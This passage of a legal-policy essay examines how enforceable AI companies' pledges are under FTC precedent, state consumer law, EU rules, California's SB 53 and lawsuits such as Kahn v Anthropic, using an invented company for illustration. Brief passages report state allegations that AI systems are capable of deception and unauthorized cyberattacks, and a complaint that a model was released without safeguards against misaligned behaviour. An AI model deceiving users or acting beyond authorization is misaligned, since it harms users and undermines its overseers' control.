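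Under the 1983 statement, the FTC also looks closely before bringing a deception case about a product that is inexpensive, often bought and easy to evaluate, because sellers of such products usually want repeat business. Visible ads in a $20-a-month assistant fit that description fairly well, but answers secretly tilted towards an advertiser are hard for users to evaluate. The agency therefore has more reason to pursue secret tilting, which a company's concern for its reputation is less likely to prevent.

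### People who paid in advance

A customer who paid $200 at the start of March for a year of Harbor has nine months of service left, worth $150, when the ads arrive. Unless the owner refunds that money, she loses it if she cancels to avoid the ads. She is in a similar position to the customers of Orkin, a pest control company that lost to the FTC in 1988.

Between 1966 and 1975, Orkin sold termite guarantees that lasted for the life of a building, as long as the customer paid a yearly fee stated in the contract. A 1968 pamphlet said that the fee "never increases". In *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Clark (1988) reproduces a memo from early 1980 in which Orkin's president weighed raising the fees anyway. The only advantage listed was about $2.3 million in extra income, assuming 5% of customers cancelled. The disadvantages included lawsuits, trouble with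 state regulators, and the chance that longer-serving employees "might feel that we are going back on our word".

In August 1980, Orkin began telling about 207,000 customers that their fees would rise by 40% or to $25, whichever was more. It told branch managers to ask anyone who mentioned the pamphlet to read out the exact wording. Orkin restored the old fee for customers who could do so and told them that a computer had made a mistake.

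The FTC filed its complaint in 1984. Its final order, *In the Matter of Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc* (1986), required the company to restore the old fees and notify each affected customer. The appeals court upheld the order. Orkin had collected more than $7 million it was not owed and had given customers nothing better in return. Customers could not have anticipated the increase, and Orkin had not shown that any competitor would give them the same fixed price. The court held that breaking so many contracts could be unfair even without deception, and that Orkin's good-faith reliance on its lawyers made no difference.

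The president's memo is a rare record of a company weighing its own promise against the money and choosing the money. By August 1984, more than 42,000 customers had cancelled, about a fifth of those notified, though the record does not give their reasons. Even if all of them left over the increase, Orkin probably came out ahead, because a 40% increase raises revenue unless about 29% of customers leave. Concern for its reputation did not make Orkin keep its promise, and the FTC's order that did came six years after the increase. The FTC judge who first ruled against Orkin ordered no refunds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Orkin Trapped Its Customers, Judge Rules; Fee Hike Voided*.

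Harbor's owner would point out that Orkin's contracts fixed the fee, whereas most software terms let the company change features. The FTC could answer that customers had paid for a year without ads, whatever the terms said. Harbor's customers have bought twelve months at most, rather than the lifetime guarantee Orkin sold, so the owner could avoid the dispute by keeping ads away from annual subscribers until they renewed, or by offering refunds.

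### Conversations from before the change

Ads also raise the question of what Harbor's owner may do with conversations it already holds. The main precedent is the case against Gateway Learning, a reading company accused of changing its privacy policy without telling customers.

Gateway had promised on its website not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003, it began renting out customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and the age ranges and gender of their children. It rewrote the policy to allow this on 20 June, told nobody, and continued until 1 July to rent information it had collected under the old policy.

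The FTC charged that Gateway had deceived customers by renting out their information while the old promise was still in force, and again by failing to notify them of the change as it had said it would. It also charged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. Howard Beales, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The settlement prohibited Gateway from sharing anything it had collected on its website before 20 June 2003 unless the customer actively agreed (FTC, 2004).

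Under this approach, a company can change its terms for future conversations if it tells people honestly, but it needs their active agreement to apply the change to past ones. Anthropic's 2025 training terms exclude older chats that users have not resumed, which fits this rule. It is less clear whether OpenAI's use of past chats to choose ads does. Gateway broke an explicit promise about sharing data, so its case is comparable only if OpenAI's earlier terms ruled out using chats for ads or gave users that impression. Users' general sense that ChatGPT was ad-free would be a weaker basis for the comparison.

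Gateway settled without admitting anything, so no judge ruled on the theory. The FTC has kept using it, though, including in a 2023 case against 1Health, a genetic testing company that had expanded the types of third parties it could share customers' data with.

Everalbum, which made an app for storing photos, agreed to a harsher remedy in 2021. It had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, which was true only in some places. It had also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after saying it would delete them. The FTC required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had built from users' pictures. In January 2024, the FTC reminded AI companies that it had ordered such deletions before.

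Having to delete a model could hurt an AI developer far more than a fine. If Harbor's owner spent $500 million training a model partly on conversations it had promised not to use, a deletion order would wipe out that investment and take the product off the market. An order to remove ads would cost it only future revenue, so breaking a promise about training could be much more expensive than breaking one about ads. But a court might think it excessive to destroy a whole general-purpose model over a small part of its training data, whereas Everalbum's face recognition depended on its users' photos.

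### Why a first breach is cheap

Most FTC cases about broken promises end in a consent order, a settlement that tells the company what to stop doing and usually lasts 20 years. Large penalties come later, if the company violates the order. The 2018 text of the statute sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments had raised to $53,088 by 2025. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

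The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly copies a practice the agency has already condemned in a case against someone else. The statute excludes consent orders from this power, so the Gateway and Everalbum settlements expose no other company to penalties. Orkin litigated its case to a final order, which the FTC could in principle use against others.

In 2021, the Supreme Court made it harder for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to get refunds for customers, ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual court route to obtain them. The FTC can still seek refunds after an administrative case, but only if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be hard to prove against a company that intended to keep its promise when it made it.

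Facebook first received an order from the FTC and later paid a penalty for violating it. In 2009, Facebook changed its site so that some information users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends, became public. The resulting order, which became final in 2012, carried no fine. It prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting how private users' information was and required it to get their consent before overriding their privacy settings. In 2019, the FTC charged Facebook with violating the order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends despite the friends' settings. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. Its share price rose on news of the settlement, which suggests that investors had expected a harsher outcome.

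Twitter had been under a Federal Trade Commission order since 2011 for failing to protect users' accounts. From 2013 to 2019, it asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to keep their accounts secure, then also used them to target ads. In 2022 it paid a $150 million penalty, about a dollar for each of the more than 140 million users who had supplied these details.

| Company | What it had told people | Result of the first case | Money paid then | Later penalty |
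|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orkin | The yearly fee is fixed | Restore old fees (1986) | No refunds in the first ruling | None known |
| Gateway Learning | No renting of personal data without consent | No sharing of old data without active agreement (2004) | $4,608 | None known |
| Twitter | It protects users' private information | Security program and audits (2011) | None | $150 million (2022) |
| Facebook | Users can keep information private | Consent before overriding settings (2012) | None | $5 billion (2019) |
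| Everalbum | Face recognition is off unless users turn it on | Delete photos and models (2021) | None | None known |

With the law included, the earlier formula for reputation becomes

q × L + p × F > A

where F is what an enforcement action would cost the company and p is the chance of one. In the invented example, ads bring Harbor's owner $500 million a year. If the FTC took three years to stop them and let the owner keep the proceeds, the owner would have earned $1.5 billion, and F would be little more than legal fees and bad press. Once the owner was under an order that covered ads, F could run to billions. Customers get much better protection against the company's next breach than they had against the first.

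Subscriptions are a partial exception, because a separate federal law on online subscriptions allows penalties and refunds without an earlier order. The law requires a company to disclose all material terms before it charges a customer. The FTC relied on it in a case against Cleo AI, a cash advance app that the agency accused of exaggerating how much cash people could get and making subscriptions hard to cancel. *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026) reported that the agency was sending that money to Cleo customers in October 2026. Harbor's owner could face a claim under the same law if it kept enrolling people in an automatically renewing "ad-free" plan after the ads had started, but probably not for abandoning the promise to people who had signed up earlier.

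### AI companies and the FTC

In its January 2024 warning, the FTC wrote that companies offering AI models must keep their commitments to customers wherever they made them, including in promotional materials and online marketplaces. On that view, a promise in a Super Bowl commercial counts as much as one in a privacy policy. The FTC also warned that a company may be as liable for failing to mention how it collects or uses customers' data as for lying about it.

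Agency staff wrote these warnings, which do not have the force of law. A new administration can also drop them, though the statute and the old cases remain. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reported that the agency had removed at least three AI posts written by the staff of its former chair, including one about open-weights models.

The FTC's enforcement against AI companies has mostly concerned false claims about present products. In September 2024, it announced cases against five companies under the name "Operation AI Comply". Three of the five involved familiar business opportunity schemes, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. Another company, DoNotPay, had advertised a "robot lawyer" that the agency said could not do a lawyer's work. None of these companies had broken a promise about its future conduct.

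The fifth company, Rytr, sold an AI writing tool that could produce detailed product reviews from very little input. The FTC argued that the tool's only likely use was to generate fake reviews, and in December 2024 it prohibited Rytr from selling any such service for 20 years. The FTC set the order aside about a year later, on 22 December 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency did so because it now thought that the alleged facts broke no law and that the order burdened innovation. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the FTC had to review its existing orders for such burdens.

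The reversal shows that even an order may not bind a company for its full term. The statute lets the FTC reopen an order whenever it believes the public interest requires doing so, so a company can hope that a later administration will change or lift its order.

The FTC still cares about AI companies' promises, however. Rytr itself had deceived nobody, and the dispute was about what its users might do. Inside Privacy reports that Andrew Ferguson, then the chairman, wanted the agency to police AI providers through its established power over deception. In its announcement, quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*, the FTC promised to keep acting against companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do. A company that broke a clear marketing pledge would fit this narrower approach much better than Rytr did.

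In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for deceiving customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". This case also concerned what a product did at the time of sale.

A policy statement that the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026 may matter more for promises like OpenAI's answer independence. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported the proposal and the request for public comment. Under the proposal, companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers, according to the summary in Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The FTC was aiming at state regulation of AI, and its argument is contestable, since a company that follows a public law hides little.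 But if steering answers to satisfy a state legislature can deceive users, secretly steering answers to satisfy an advertiser should be an easier case. OpenAI also made its promise in writing, so the FTC would have an express claim to cite.

The agency would still need to find the steering. It can demand internal documents, which gives it a better chance than outside researchers have.

### State attorneys general

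Every state has its own consumer protection law, which its attorney general can enforce without waiting for the FTC. When Orkin raised its fees, officials in seventeen states questioned whether it could do so, and Louisiana sued under state law (Armstrong, 1988, *Guste v. Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc*).

Many of these laws allow penalties for a first violation, which removes the main weakness of the federal system. California allows up to $2,500 per violation. A company that deceived a million Californians could in theory owe $2.5 billion, though courts have wide discretion and usually impose far less. In November 2022, Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million over claims that it had misled users about location tracking. It had kept recording the locations of people who turned off one setting but not another. The sum was large for a first settlement but equalled only about half a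 day of its parent company's revenue that year.

In September 2024, Texas applied its ordinary consumer law to Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals a generative AI system for summarizing patients' records. Pieces had advertised that the system made severe errors less than once in 100,000 uses. Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but a five-year settlement requires it to explain how it calculates any accuracy figure it advertises and to warn customers about harmful uses of its products. The case suggests that precise claims are more likely than vague ones to lead to enforcement, which may encourage companies to make vaguer claims.

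State cases against leading AI companies became much larger in 2026. Several states sued OpenAI in October, claiming that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (2026). They also accuse the company of failing to control advanced systems capable of deception and unauthorized cyberattacks. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. These allegations are mainly about harm. Where the states rely on OpenAI's public statements about safety, the courts may have to decide which were factual claims and which were puffery.

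Attorneys general have also pointed out that a new owner can undo a voluntary promise. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities, was in bankruptcy in October 2026 and had recently restricted what minors could do on its platform. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) announced a filing by 40 attorneys general, who warned that the restrictions were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. The company also held records of private conversations about users' mental health and relationships, which might be among its more valuable assets.

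In 2000, the FTC sued Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop, for trying to sell customer records that it had promised never to share. The proposed settlement allowed a sale only to a buyer in a related business that accepted the old privacy promises. Agencies can thus require a buyer to keep the seller's promises as a condition of the sale, but they have to act before the buyer takes over. The FTC had an opportunity to do this in Toysmart's case because a bankruptcy court had to approve the sale. An ordinary takeover, such as Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, has no comparable step at which agencies can enforce promises to consumers.

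### Firm commitments in European law

European Union law comes closer to dealing with broken pledges directly. Article 6(2)(b) of Directive 2005/29/EC, on unfair commercial practices, treats a company's failure to honor a commitment in a code of conduct as misleading if four conditions are met. The company must have undertaken to follow the code and told consumers that it is bound by it. The commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. The breach must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made.

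A single company's blog post may not count as a code of conduct. The directive describes a code as rules for "traders who undertake to be bound", which sounds like an industry agreement, though it also allows a code that one trader draws up. If the article did apply, Anthropic's promise of no sponsored links and OpenAI's promise to label every ad would probably qualify, because both are firm and anyone can check them. Both companies' promises about what influences answers are just as firm but much harder to verify, so the article would help users less with those.

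Another part of Article 6 prohibits misleading consumers about "the extent of the trader's commitments", even if the trader has not signed a code of conduct. It would cover a company that let people go on believing in a pledge it had abandoned. In coordinated cross-border cases, EU countries must be able to impose fines, with a maximum of at least 4% of the company's yearly turnover in the countries affected. They can do this without an earlier order against the company.

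Since 27 September 2026, EU law has held companies' claims about their future environmental performance to a stricter standard. A company making such a claim must have clear, public commitments and a realistic plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must regularly check its progress. A rule like this would have caught many of the emissions targets that companies stopped mentioning before the results were known. No equivalent rule exists for promises about ads or privacy. A yearly independent check on whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers would be more useful to its users than another statement from OpenAI.

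### When a safety policy becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies a similar idea to AI safety. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people.

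SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages these risks or whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and does not have to show that a consumer relied on the statement. This matters because the people at risk from a dangerous model are mostly not its customers. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

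Under SB 53, a developer can still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it illegal to quietly remove a material commitment. Anthropic set roughly the same standard for itself in its ad-free pledge, but without a deadline.

A company can also keep its legal framework separate from its more ambitious promises. In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The promise to pause, which it dropped two months later, was in the voluntary policy. Lying about that policy could still violate the rule against misleading statements, but weakening the policy is not the same as lying about it. Laws like SB 53 may encourage companies to put as little as possible in the document that binds them.

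The penalty is small for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A serious failure might involve many violations, and a finding that a company broke its own safety framework would hurt it in other ways, including in lawsuits by customers or investors. But no developer would delay an important model for long just to avoid a fine of this size.

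New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

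The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group read the framework as requiring protections against misaligned behavior in any such model. OpenAI replied that those protections were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous on this point.

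Under the FTC's rule, a company that makes an ambiguous claim can be liable if one reading of it is false. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, and its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith may help a developer that adopts the more convenient reading. The Midas Project could not take the question to court, because only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties.

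## What customers and investors can win in court

A customer who paid for something and did not get it can sue without waiting for the government to act. On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic must face such a suit from two subscribers to its most expensive consumer plans. Their case is easier to win than one about a promise to stay ad-free because it concerns a number on a sales page.

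### Twenty times more usage

Anthropic's paid plans for individuals differ mainly in how much people can use Claude. When the suit began in June 2026, Anthropic's sales page offered customers who paid more "5x or 20x more usage than Pro", and at checkout Anthropic told buyers of the $200 plan that they would save 50%.

The multiples of five and twenty applied to five-hour sessions. Anthropic launched the Max plans in April 2025 and added weekly limits a few months later, according to Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms*. Max subscribers had higher weekly limits than Pro subscribers, but not five or twenty times higher. The slogan may therefore have been accurate when Anthropic wrote it, but the company kept it after changing the product.

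Karl Kahn, who upgraded to the $200 plan in April 2026, based his case on Anthropic's own figures. In July 2025, the company had emailed subscribers to say how many hours a week most of them could expect to use Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Each subscriber received only the email for their own plan, so they couldn't check the usage multiples between plans without seeing other people's emails. Kahn's lawyers, Vaca, Daffan and colleagues (2026), compared the three emails in *Kahn v Anthropic PBC COMPLAINT*.

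| Plan | Monthly price | Advertised usage | Sonnet 4, hours a week | Multiple of Pro's weekly hours | Opus 4, hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $17–$20 | – | 40–80 | 1 | Not given |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5 times Pro | 140–280 | 3.5 | 15–35 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20 times Pro | 240–480 | 6 | 24–40 |

Twenty times Pro's allowance would have been 800 to 1,600 hours of Sonnet 4 a week. (This can exceed the 168 hours in a week because people can run several copies of Claude at once.) The $200 plan also didn't provide the advertised saving. It gave 1.7 times as many Sonnet hours as the $100 plan for twice the price, so each hour cost about 17% more. Kahn also found that a single fully used five-hour session could use 15% of his weekly allowance, so seven such sessions would exceed it.

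Anthropic replied that its terms clearly referred to usage per session and would not mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026). The title of Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* gives the other part of its defense.

### What the judge let through

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim, so Judge Alex Tse has not decided whether Anthropic misled anyone. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, Tse asked whether a significant portion of consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. Tse reasoned that because customers pay by the month, they could plausibly expect twenty times Pro's usage over a month.

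The asterisk after "more usage" on the sales page led only to a note that usage limits applied. The explanation that the multiples were per session was "two hyperlinks away" from the main sales pages, according to Tse, quoted in *Anthropic reportedly must face claims its Claude Max ads misled users* (Constantin, 2026). By that reasoning, an exit clause protects a company better the closer it is to the promise. Anthropic's line about revisiting "this approach" is in the post with its ad-free pledge but not in its Super Bowl slogan.

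The plaintiffs can go ahead with claims for breach of contract and for negligent misrepresentation, which means making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it. One plaintiff, Solomon Smith, can also sue under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which covers purchases for personal, family or household use. Tse found that the other plaintiff, Kahn, had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal purposes, but Kahn may try again. Other subscribers could face the same difficulty, because many people who pay $200 a month for a coding tool use it for work.

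Tse dismissed the claims under two other California laws, on unfair competition and false advertising. Tse also rejected the argument that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening usage limits during billing periods. This part of the ruling matters most for marketing pledges because it concerns a company that changes its product after customers have paid.

In July 2026, another California judge was more receptive to owners of Meta's Portal display devices, who complained that the company had made the devices obsolete by removing major apps. Mealey's *Judge Won’t Dismiss Claims Against Meta For Making ‘Portal’ Products Obsolete* (2026) reports that the judge declined to dismiss their unfairness claim. The Portal owners had bought a device outright, while a Claude subscriber who dislikes the new limits loses at most the rest of a month's subscription. Two early rulings don't establish a rule,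 but this difference fits the Orkin case, in which customers had paid for a lifetime guarantee.

A case against Perplexity may test whether customers can win when a company cuts a service during their subscription term. Two users accuse Perplexity of selling fixed-term subscriptions and then "dramatically" reducing the service partway through without notice, according to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*. If they prove this and still lose, Harbor's annual subscribers would have little hope of a refund when Harbor introduces ads in the fourth month.

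Shortly before the ruling, Anthropic replaced Max 20x with a plan called Ultra at the same price. Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) reports that Anthropic advertises Ultra as having ten times Pro's weekly capacity, and the $100 plan as having five times Pro's capacity per session and per week. Anthropic thus corrected what the plaintiffs had complained about. The lawsuit is a likely cause, although angry customers and competition from OpenAI would also have pushed the company to make this change. The plaintiffs had until 2 December to amend their complaint. If they did not, Anthropic has until 16 December to answer the current one.

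### Why "never" is harder to enforce than "20x"

If a Harbor subscriber sued because the owner had promised never to run ads and now does, she would have to show that this promise about the future was part of what she bought. Kahn could instead compare a number with what he received in the month he paid for.

Negligent misrepresentation, one of the claims that survived against Anthropic, probably won't help the subscriber, because in California it requires a false statement about a past or existing fact. A broken promise can count as fraud, but only if the company never intended to keep it. Harbor's owner can answer that the promise was sincere in 2026 and that circumstances changed in 2028, and the subscriber can't show otherwise without internal emails. Her case is stronger if the owner left "ad-free" on the sales page after the ads began.

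A contract claim doesn't depend on the owner's intentions, but it requires a definite promise that is part of the contract. Harbor's pledge to "put you first" is puffery, so no court would award damages for breaking it. A promise in a blog post is more definite, but companies usually state in their terms of service that those terms are the whole agreement. Facebook users who blamed Meta for letting hackers take over their accounts had a related problem, because the judge found that they had not directly alleged a breach of contract, according to Mealey's *Hacked Facebook Account Plaintiffs Don't Plead Meta Broke A Promise, Judge Says* (2026).

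Vague wording doesn't always favor the company, though. *Meta Must Face Contract Claim In Facebook Ad Pricing Suit* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that advertisers accused Meta of secretly changing its ad auctions so that they paid more than it had promised, and that their contract claim survived because of "ambiguity" in Meta's agreements. Someone suing over ads in Claude could similarly use the two possible meanings of "this approach", if she could first persuade the court to treat the blog post as part of her contract.

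A precise number in a pledge does not guarantee a win in court. In *Bodenburg v. Apple* (2025), a customer who paid for 200 gigabytes of online storage argued that Apple should have added it to the five gigabytes everyone gets free. The federal appeals court for California and other western states rejected the claim because Apple had given her what it described.

### Did the customer rely on the promise?

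A customer who claims a company misled her usually has to show that its statement influenced her. Kahn says he saw the multiples and the 50% saving on the screens where he upgraded. Most Harbor subscribers will never have read the blog post that ruled out ads, and some who did would have subscribed anyway. A company that puts its pledge on the checkout page therefore takes on more legal risk than one that publishes it elsewhere.

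Apple's customers could show this more easily, because Apple had used AI features to sell phones. In June 2024, Apple presented a more capable version of its assistant, Siri, then featured it in commercials for the iPhone 16. In March 2025, it postponed the features and withdrew a commercial. Customers sued that month, saying they had bought phones, or paid more for them, because of abilities that did not exist. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing.

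Apple's statements were partly about the future, so the settlement shows that a promise about the future can cost a company money. But Apple had tied its promise to the purchase of an expensive phone, and buyers could argue that the commercials described the phone already on sale. It is also easier to show that a feature never arrived than to show that a company broke a promise never to do something and that a customer suffered a loss as a result.

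### What did the customer lose?

A subscriber who sees an ad below an answer loses nothing measurable, so her best argument is that she paid for an ad-free service and got a cheaper one with ads. California's courts accept this sort of reasoning. In a 2011 case about locks wrongly labelled "Made in U.S.A.", the state's supreme court held that buyers had lost money if they would not have bought the locks without the label, even though the locks worked.

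Someone still has to put a price on the difference between a subscription with ads and one without. In the invented example, if a court decided that being ad-free accounted for $20 of Harbor's $200 subscription, ten million subscribers would be owed $200 million for a year of ads. Ads earn Harbor $500 million a year, so its owner would still be $300 million better off. Damages would cancel the gain only if they reached $50 a subscriber.

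If the company broke a pledge against ads by putting them only in the free version, subscribers would have lost nothing and free users would have paid nothing. This form of breach would therefore be the cheapest to defend in court, and it would also drive away the fewest paying customers.

Free users have better prospects when the promise concerns their data. Google told people they could stop it from saving their activity by turning off a setting, but it kept collecting data from other companies' apps that used its software. In *Rodriguez v. Google*, a jury decided in September 2025 that this had invaded the privacy of about 98 million people, who did not have to show that they had paid Google, and awarded them $425.7 million.

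The jury's award came to about $4.34 per person before lawyers' fees, five years after the suit against Google began. The plaintiffs had asked for more than $31 billion. They later asked the judge to order Google to hand over a further $2.36 billion, their estimate of what it had earned from the data, but the judge refused in early 2026. If their estimate was right, Google earned several times what the jury awarded. The jury was judging a description of how a setting worked at the time. A user who sued because Google had changed the setting, and had told people so, would have had a much weaker case.

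### When the terms allow the change

Amazon customers brought the closest case yet to a suit over ads in an AI assistant. Prime members could watch Prime Video with few or no commercials until January 2024, when Amazon began showing ads and charging $2.99 a month to avoid them. Some members who had already paid for a year sued for breach of contract and deception.

A federal judge in Washington State dismissed the members' case against Amazon in early 2025. Amazon's terms barred it from raising the price in the middle of a membership but let it change or remove benefits. The members argued that paying $2.99 to keep what they already had was a price increase. The judge decided that Amazon had removed a benefit, which the terms allowed.

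The members' argument makes more sense economically, since anyone who wanted the same service after January had to pay more. But the ruling follows the wording of the contract, and most AI companies reserve similar freedom. Anthropic, for example, wrote on its sales page that "Price and plans are subject to change at Anthropic's discretion."

That line did not protect Anthropic from the contract claim in Kahn's case, probably because Kahn objected to something Anthropic was still advertising when he bought it, while Amazon announced its change in advance and then described the new service accurately. A right to change the product is no defense to selling one that doesn't match its description, but it does help a company that changes the product and the description together, as OpenAI did when it introduced ads. A consumer protection agency can call a change unfair even where the contract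 allows it.

### Getting to court at all

Many companies' terms prevent customers from suing together, which matters because hardly anyone will pursue a company alone over $30 or a year of ads in a chatbot. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple had been charged $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. Their contract required them to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and it prohibited group claims. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule against such terms.

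Since 2023, OpenAI's consumer terms have required arbitration for US users who don't opt out within 30 days. The terms also bar class actions. Anthropic's terms, as quoted in Kahn's complaint, send disputes to the courts in San Francisco. Kahn and Smith can therefore seek to represent everyone who bought a Max plan through the website or desktop app since April 2025, although the judge has not yet approved that class. These terms leave Anthropic more exposed to customer lawsuits than OpenAI, though Anthropic could change them for future disputes.

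Arbitration clauses don't always keep customers out of court. A judge refused to let Microsoft use arbitration to escape a suit by ChatGPT users over its cloud computing deal with OpenAI, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Arbitration can also become expensive for a company if enough people file at once, because the company usually pays most of the fees. Amazon dropped its clause in 2021 after customers filed more than 75,000 claims, which is why the Prime Video case could go to court.

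### Waiting too long

Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its turn towards profit, trying to enforce what he said was an assurance from its founders that it would remain a nonprofit working for humanity's benefit. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, further than most suits over a founding mission get.

In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had made an enforceable promise or broken it. Musk was a donor with a long record of private correspondence with the founders. An ordinary ChatGPT user who admired OpenAI's mission in 2019 would have no such record and probably no right to bring the claim.

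Time limits on lawsuits can make it hard to sue over a promise that a company weakens gradually. If OpenAI weakened answer independence in small steps over five years, a user who sued after the first step would have almost no loss to show. A user who waited until the loss was clear might face the argument that she sued too late because she should have noticed the change years earlier.

### What a stock listing adds

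Investors face fewer obstacles than customers. A registration statement like the one Anthropic filed in October includes the prospectus that investors receive. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares sold under such a statement recover losses if it contained a materially false claim or omitted a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and they usually don't need to have read the document.

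Suppose Harbor's prospectus says, "We have no plans to show ads," when the owner has already signed a contract with an advertising firm. Harbor sold 100 million shares at $40, and the price falls to $30 when the contract becomes public. Investors who still hold their shares could claim up to $10 a share, or $1 billion in total. Harbor could reduce that amount by showing that part of the fall had another cause. The full $1 billion is twice what the ads would earn in a year and far more than subscribers could expect to win.

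If the owner signs the contract a year after the sale, investors have no claim under Section 11. Liability depends on whether the statement was true when the registration took effect, and it was. Liability to investors gives a company a strong reason to be honest about its current plans but does not stop it from changing them.

Investors must also have lost money. If Harbor's shares rise to $44 on the news of ads, its shareholders have nothing to recover. Ending a pledge that costs a company money may raise its share price. Shareholder suits are therefore most useful for promises that investors themselves value, such as one on data security, where a breach can scare off large customers.

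Investors, like customers, struggle to win lawsuits over puffery. After regulators accused Goldman Sachs of misleading clients, its shareholders spent more than a decade suing over statements such as "Our clients' interests always come first". In 2023 an appeals court ended their class action because it found too weak a link between such general statements and the fall in the share price.

### Warnings in the prospectus

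Nolan reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing deal with risks to the business, including that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies write such warnings partly for legal protection, because an investor who was warned of a danger will find it hard to argue that the company hid it.

The protection weakens if the risk a company warns about has already occurred. Facebook warned investors that its business could suffer if outsiders misused its users' data. Shareholders sued, saying the company already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done this. An appeals court let that part of their case proceed in 2023, and in 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal without ruling on the question. Under the appeals court's reasoning, Harbor's owner could not safely warn that it "may" introduce ads if it had already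 decided to do so.

A company can also use a warning to prepare for abandoning a pledge. If Harbor's prospectus explains that staying ad-free may limit revenue and that the policy may change, investors can't object later. But few subscribers will read the prospectus before they sign up, and those who saw only the commercials will have received a different message. Because the prospectus is public, their lawyer could quote the warning as proof that the owner had doubts.

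### What shareholders may want

The October filing was a draft, with a warning on its cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Anthropic soon amended it, adding third-quarter results and new text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company lost $567 million from operations in the quarter on revenue of $17.0 billion, and it had $895.4 billion of computing commitments, equal to about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's pace. Revenue is growing and the payments will be spread out, but shareholders will still have reason to ask about any source of income that Anthropic has renounced.

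Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit how Anthropic makes money from its most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Such a company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

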